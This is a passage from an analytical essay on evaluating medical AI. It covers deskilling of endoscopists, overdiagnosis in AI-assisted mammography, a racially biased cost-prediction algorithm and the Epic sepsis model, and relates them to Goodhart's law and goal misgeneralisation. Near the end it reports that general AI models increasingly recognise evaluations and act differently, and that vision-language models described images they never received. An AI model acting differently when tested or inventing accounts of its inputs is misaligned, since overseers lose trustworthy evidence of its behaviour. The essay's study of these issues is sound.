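The Norwegian result is even less certain for the inexperienced doctors. Some did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14. That phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors in training should have improved in that time anyway. A steady detection rate could mean that AI did no harm, or that it cancelled out some of the normal improvement.

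These doctors were also the only ones the AI clearly helped, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend giving it to trainees first. An editorial described in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that trainees could come to rely on it too much, hiding gaps in their skill until it is removed. A training programme could check for this by having trainees do some procedures without AI and tracking those results separately.

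A three-year study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is more reassuring about long exposure to AI. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms. In the other rooms, doctors' detection rates did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seemed to improve. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have masked some loss of skill.

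### Were the comparison groups worse than usual?

Deskilling would also affect how to read the trials that support AI. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, points out in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that doctors in earlier trials may have performed worse than usual in the group without AI because they were using AI on other patients. In the Polish study, doctors did 2.9 percentage points better on days with AI than on days without it, but they had done better still before AI was introduced, so comparing only those days could mislead.

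In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. A large US study largely avoids this problem. Calafiore reports that it compared 42 Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly selected to receive AI devices with 97 that did not receive them, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

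That is a gain of about 5 points relative to the other facilities. Worse performance by doctors used to AI can't explain the gain, because the comparison uses results from before the devices arrived and from facilities that never received them. So AI does seem to help in colonoscopy, at least while it is available. The study did not test how the doctors performed without the devices.

The Swedish mammography trial is open to Mori's objection. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so the same people read for both groups. If using AI had made them less careful in the sessions without it, the trial would overstate AI's benefit. Nobody has shown that this happened. A comparison with their detection rates before the trial would help settle the question.

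### Finding more, or preventing deaths

Screening is meant to prevent deaths from cancer, but measuring its effect on deaths takes many years, so researchers usually count the cancers or adenomas that doctors find. Detection is a proxy objective too, and AI could increase it without a proportional fall in deaths.

In colonoscopy, the adenoma detection rate has a good record as a proxy, because patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the link exists because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. A careful doctor washes the bowel wall and looks behind its folds, and so finds dangerous growths as well as tiny polyps.

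AI can raise the detection rate in another way, by marking small polyps that are already on the screen, but it can't detect those behind a fold the doctor has skipped. Suppose a careful doctor finds adenomas in 35% of patients, and a hasty one finds them in 25% without AI and 35% with it. Although their rates now match, the hasty doctor's patients may still be at higher risk.

The trials are consistent with this concern. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In the 22 trials that reported advanced growths, which are more likely to become cancer, the rate rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, a small gain that could still be valuable. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are harmless. Removing them adds cost and worry without preventing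 cancer.

More seriously, the letter notes that doctors in the Japanese study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. It suggests that AI distracted doctors with trivial polyps. But invasive cancers are often large and hard to miss, so it seems more likely that patients with cancer ended up in the rooms without AI for some other reason. The distraction explanation also fits poorly with the review of randomised trials, in which AI slightly increased the number of advanced growths found.

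In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy because the evidence about its effect on cancer cases and deaths was very uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* says large studies such as ACCEPT, which included the Polish centres, will be needed to measure those outcomes.

In breast screening, the main concern is overdiagnosis, finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman has treatment she did not need, and her case counts as a success in the detection figures. Doctors can't tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so researchers look for indirect signs. One is a rise in cancers found in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* describes researchers using this sign to look for overdiagnosis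 with the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software.

The German figures give some reason for concern about overdiagnosis. Screening found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, made up of about 0.6 in situ and 0.4 invasive cancers, and chance could explain the rise in invasive cancers. In Sweden, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, which an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The number of lowest-grade in situ cancers also did not rise. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so some may have posed little threat.

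The Swedish totals show how overdiagnosis could inflate sensitivity. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should have about the same number of cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Most of the gap must therefore come from cancers that AI helped to find earlier or that would otherwise never have been diagnosed.

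Even if all 65 cancers were overdiagnosed, which is unlikely, excluding them would leave sensitivity at 76.9% (273 of 355), still above the 73.8% without AI. But the improvement would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later screening rounds could show how many of the 65 cancers were found early. If AI had found them early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screen, and the two groups' totals should move closer together. If the gap remained, overdiagnosis would be the more likely explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial's three published analyses measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

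## Comparisons with other high-stakes AI: what carries over

AI safety researchers and policymakers cite medical studies as evidence about AI in general. That makes sense only if the failures seen in imaging also occur, for similar reasons, in systems that don't analyze images. Two such systems used in hospitals offer a good test. One selected patients for extra care, and the other warned staff about sepsis.

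### Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralisation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Short calls may be a fair sign of an efficient call centre until the manager pays staff for short calls and staff start hanging up on customers with difficult problems.

Goal misgeneralisation means a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong target. The standard example is an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Its reward had been correct throughout, but during training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

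| Imaging failure | Goodhart's law | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises the adenoma detection rate by marking tiny polyps | Fits. The rate was a good sign of careful inspection until software could raise it without any | Does not fit. The software does what its developers intended |
| Pneumonia models recognise the hospital | Fits. Test scores rose as the models got worse elsewhere | Fits partly. A new hospital's images may contain none of the cues |
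| A model for collapsed lungs looks for chest drains | Fits loosely. The score overstates the model's use to a doctor | Fits. The model still finds drains, but new patients have none |
| Labels from reports leave out enlarged hearts | Does not fit. The labels were poor before anyone trained on them | Does not fit |
| A scanner upgrade raises every score | Does not fit | Does not fit. The model still ranks patients well, and only the threshold is wrong |
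| Radiologists overlook cancers that the AI did not mark | Does not fit | Does not fit. The error lies in how people respond |

Even the chest-drain model is an imperfect example of goal misgeneralisation, because it applies a fixed rule to one image at a time and does not pursue a goal. A game-playing agent, or a language model that works through a task in many steps, can find new ways to pursue the wrong goal. The drain case is good evidence that training cannot separate two rules that agree on the training data, but not of what a more capable system would do with the wrong rule.

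Half of the failures in the table fit neither term. A better training target would have helped with the enlarged hearts, but not with the scanner upgrade or the overlooked cancers.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

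The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical costs. It automatically flagged patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a developer who checked predicted costs against actual ones would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and Black patients' lower trust in the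 health system, among other causes.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
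| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets sound reasonable, and the models' accuracy differed much less than the share of Black patients they selected.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, using illnesses that no model could have known about in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

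The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version, but the paper has no results from its use. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

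Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, arguing that the score was one of many inputs and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment records do not support that defence. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. But human review corrected very little of the error, as in several of the imaging experiments.

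This case is more like the labels that developers took from radiology reports than like the chest drains. Cost was a biased measure of need from the start, so neither Goodhart's law nor goal misgeneralisation describes the problem well. Testing on new patients would not have exposed the bias if the test had also used cost to measure need. The researchers found it because they could see the software's inputs, its target and the patients' health, which outside auditors of imaging products rarely can.

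### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

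Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise. The sensitivity of Google's mammography system likewise depended on which cancers researchers counted.

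The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of five Epic models and found lower and more variable performance than the company had reported.

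The model also had a problem similar to the chest-drain one. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the prescription looks accurate in a test, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It no longer relied on billing codes, and each hospital could tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The table gives the new version's results at the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

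| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The thresholds differ even more than those for the Swiss mammography machines, partly because each health system had tuned its own copy of the model. A hospital that used Emory's threshold with Michigan's copy would catch fewer than 60% of cases. The last row shows patients who already had sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model could not have helped them, so its sensitivity among all sepsis patients is lower than 60%.

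Most alerts were still false. By a stricter measure, which counts an alert as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

No test confirms sepsis the way a biopsy confirms cancer. The study counted a patient as infected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. That could favour the new version, whose alerts were live while the old one ran silently. However, sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four systems, which suggests the effect was small.

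The original version has remained in use despite the evidence against it, as computer-aided detection did in mammography. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### How a major AI safety report uses medical studies

As an example of people losing skills through AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI was introduced. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeats the figure and adds that the procedure was colonoscopy, so the figure almost certainly comes from the Polish study.

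The figure is misleading. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. "Tumours" also suggests cancer, but these were mostly small polyps.

The number understates the change. The wording also makes the study seem more conclusive than it was, because the fall had other possible causes and the Norwegian trial found no significant decline. The safety report calls for further studies, but it also uses the result to support a broader claim, that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking. A decline in spotting polyps on live video is weak evidence for that claim.

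The safety report's account of automation bias is more accurate. It says the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which matches the mixed results of the reader experiments. But its section on human autonomy does not mention that radiologists with AI found more cancers in the Swedish trial. The report also describes "reliance drills", which test whether an organisation's staff depend too much on AI. The medical evidence supports that idea fairly well, because a hospital cannot otherwise tell how its doctors would perform without AI.

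### Software that drafts the report

Software that drafts imaging reports is broader in scope than a classifier that scores one disease, but narrower than a general model that can write about anything. A draft may cover dozens of findings, compare the image with earlier ones and state that a finding is absent.

In late 2026 the US products were still awaiting authorisation. FDA has given breakthrough designations to Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays and to one from Harrison.ai, which petitioned to skip review. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the software as investigational and says that only 16% of devices with this designation have reached the market.

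According to the company, its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test on 14 types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The announcement has no figure for the mistakes a draft could introduce, such as an invented finding or a tumour described as absent. A hospital would also need that figure to judge the software.

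The effect of a prefilled report on image reading is easier to study. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight trainee radiologists and medical students read 35 chest X-rays from intensive care three times, at least two weeks apart. The readers typed a report in the first session, filled in a template in the second, and were given a template already filled in by a research model in the third. The researchers measured agreement with six experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

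| | Typed report | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Agreement with experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Novices' gaze on the X-ray | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| More experienced readers' gaze on the X-ray | 8.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds or less | 6.5 seconds |

The more experienced readers' figure for the plain template was 6.1 seconds, and their changes could be due to chance. The template accounted for four fifths of the time saved and the AI for the rest. The AI accounted for the better agreement, but practice may have contributed because the sessions always came in the same order.

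Novices looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long with the AI's draft as when they typed. That may be efficient, since their agreement with the experts rose. But with either template, readers gave less attention to the tips of the lungs and to areas outside the lungs and heart, which the template did not cover. A longer draft could also direct attention towards whatever it mentions.

The study cannot show how often readers accept a wrong draft, because the researchers planted no errors. The readers knew the model was a work in progress, and six of the eight had little trust in it. The model alone scored 0.81, so the readers lost accuracy by overruling it. Readers who had used a good product for a year might instead accept drafts they should overrule.

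The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The same may happen with AI-drafted imaging reports, because accepting a draft takes one click, while adding a missing finding means noticing it and writing a new sentence.

AI-written drafts would also make radiologists' reports less useful for checking the AI, because agreement means little if the AI wrote most of the report. Developers who later train models on such reports would be teaching them the earlier model's mistakes. Hospitals could save every draft alongside the final version, as the Mayo Clinic does with corrected outlines, and have radiologists read a sample of images without a draft.

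### Where imaging is the easier case, and where it is the harder one

Other AI systems may be harder to oversee than imaging models. A biopsy or a later screen can often show whether a patient scored by a mammography model had cancer, but no comparable test shows whether a patient needed a care programme. Even a count of chronic illnesses includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so patients with poor access to care can look healthier than they are.

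An imaging classifier also can't detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and act differently from how they would in use. A silent trial works for mammography because the software processes a trial image like any other. Good trial results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognise the trial.

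In other respects, imaging AI is harder to test. Testers can ask a general model the same question in many forms, give it tools, change one fact at a time or have specialists search for its worst behaviour. Developers of imaging classifiers have fewer options and often need new labelled images for each test. Even with the extra options, a general model's account of how it reached an answer needs checking like any other output, because the vision-language models in the *Mirage* experiments described images they had never received. The safety report also warns that failing to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

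Sepsis cases also accumulate much faster than breast cancers. Grampian found 450 cancers in three years, while Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months. A hospital could therefore detect a decline in a sepsis model much sooner, if it trusts the label. Code that must pass a test can be checked within minutes, while advice whose effects take years to appear may be harder to check than a mammogram. How soon a system's output can be reliably checked is probably a better guide to which imaging lessons apply than whether the system is a classifier or a general model.
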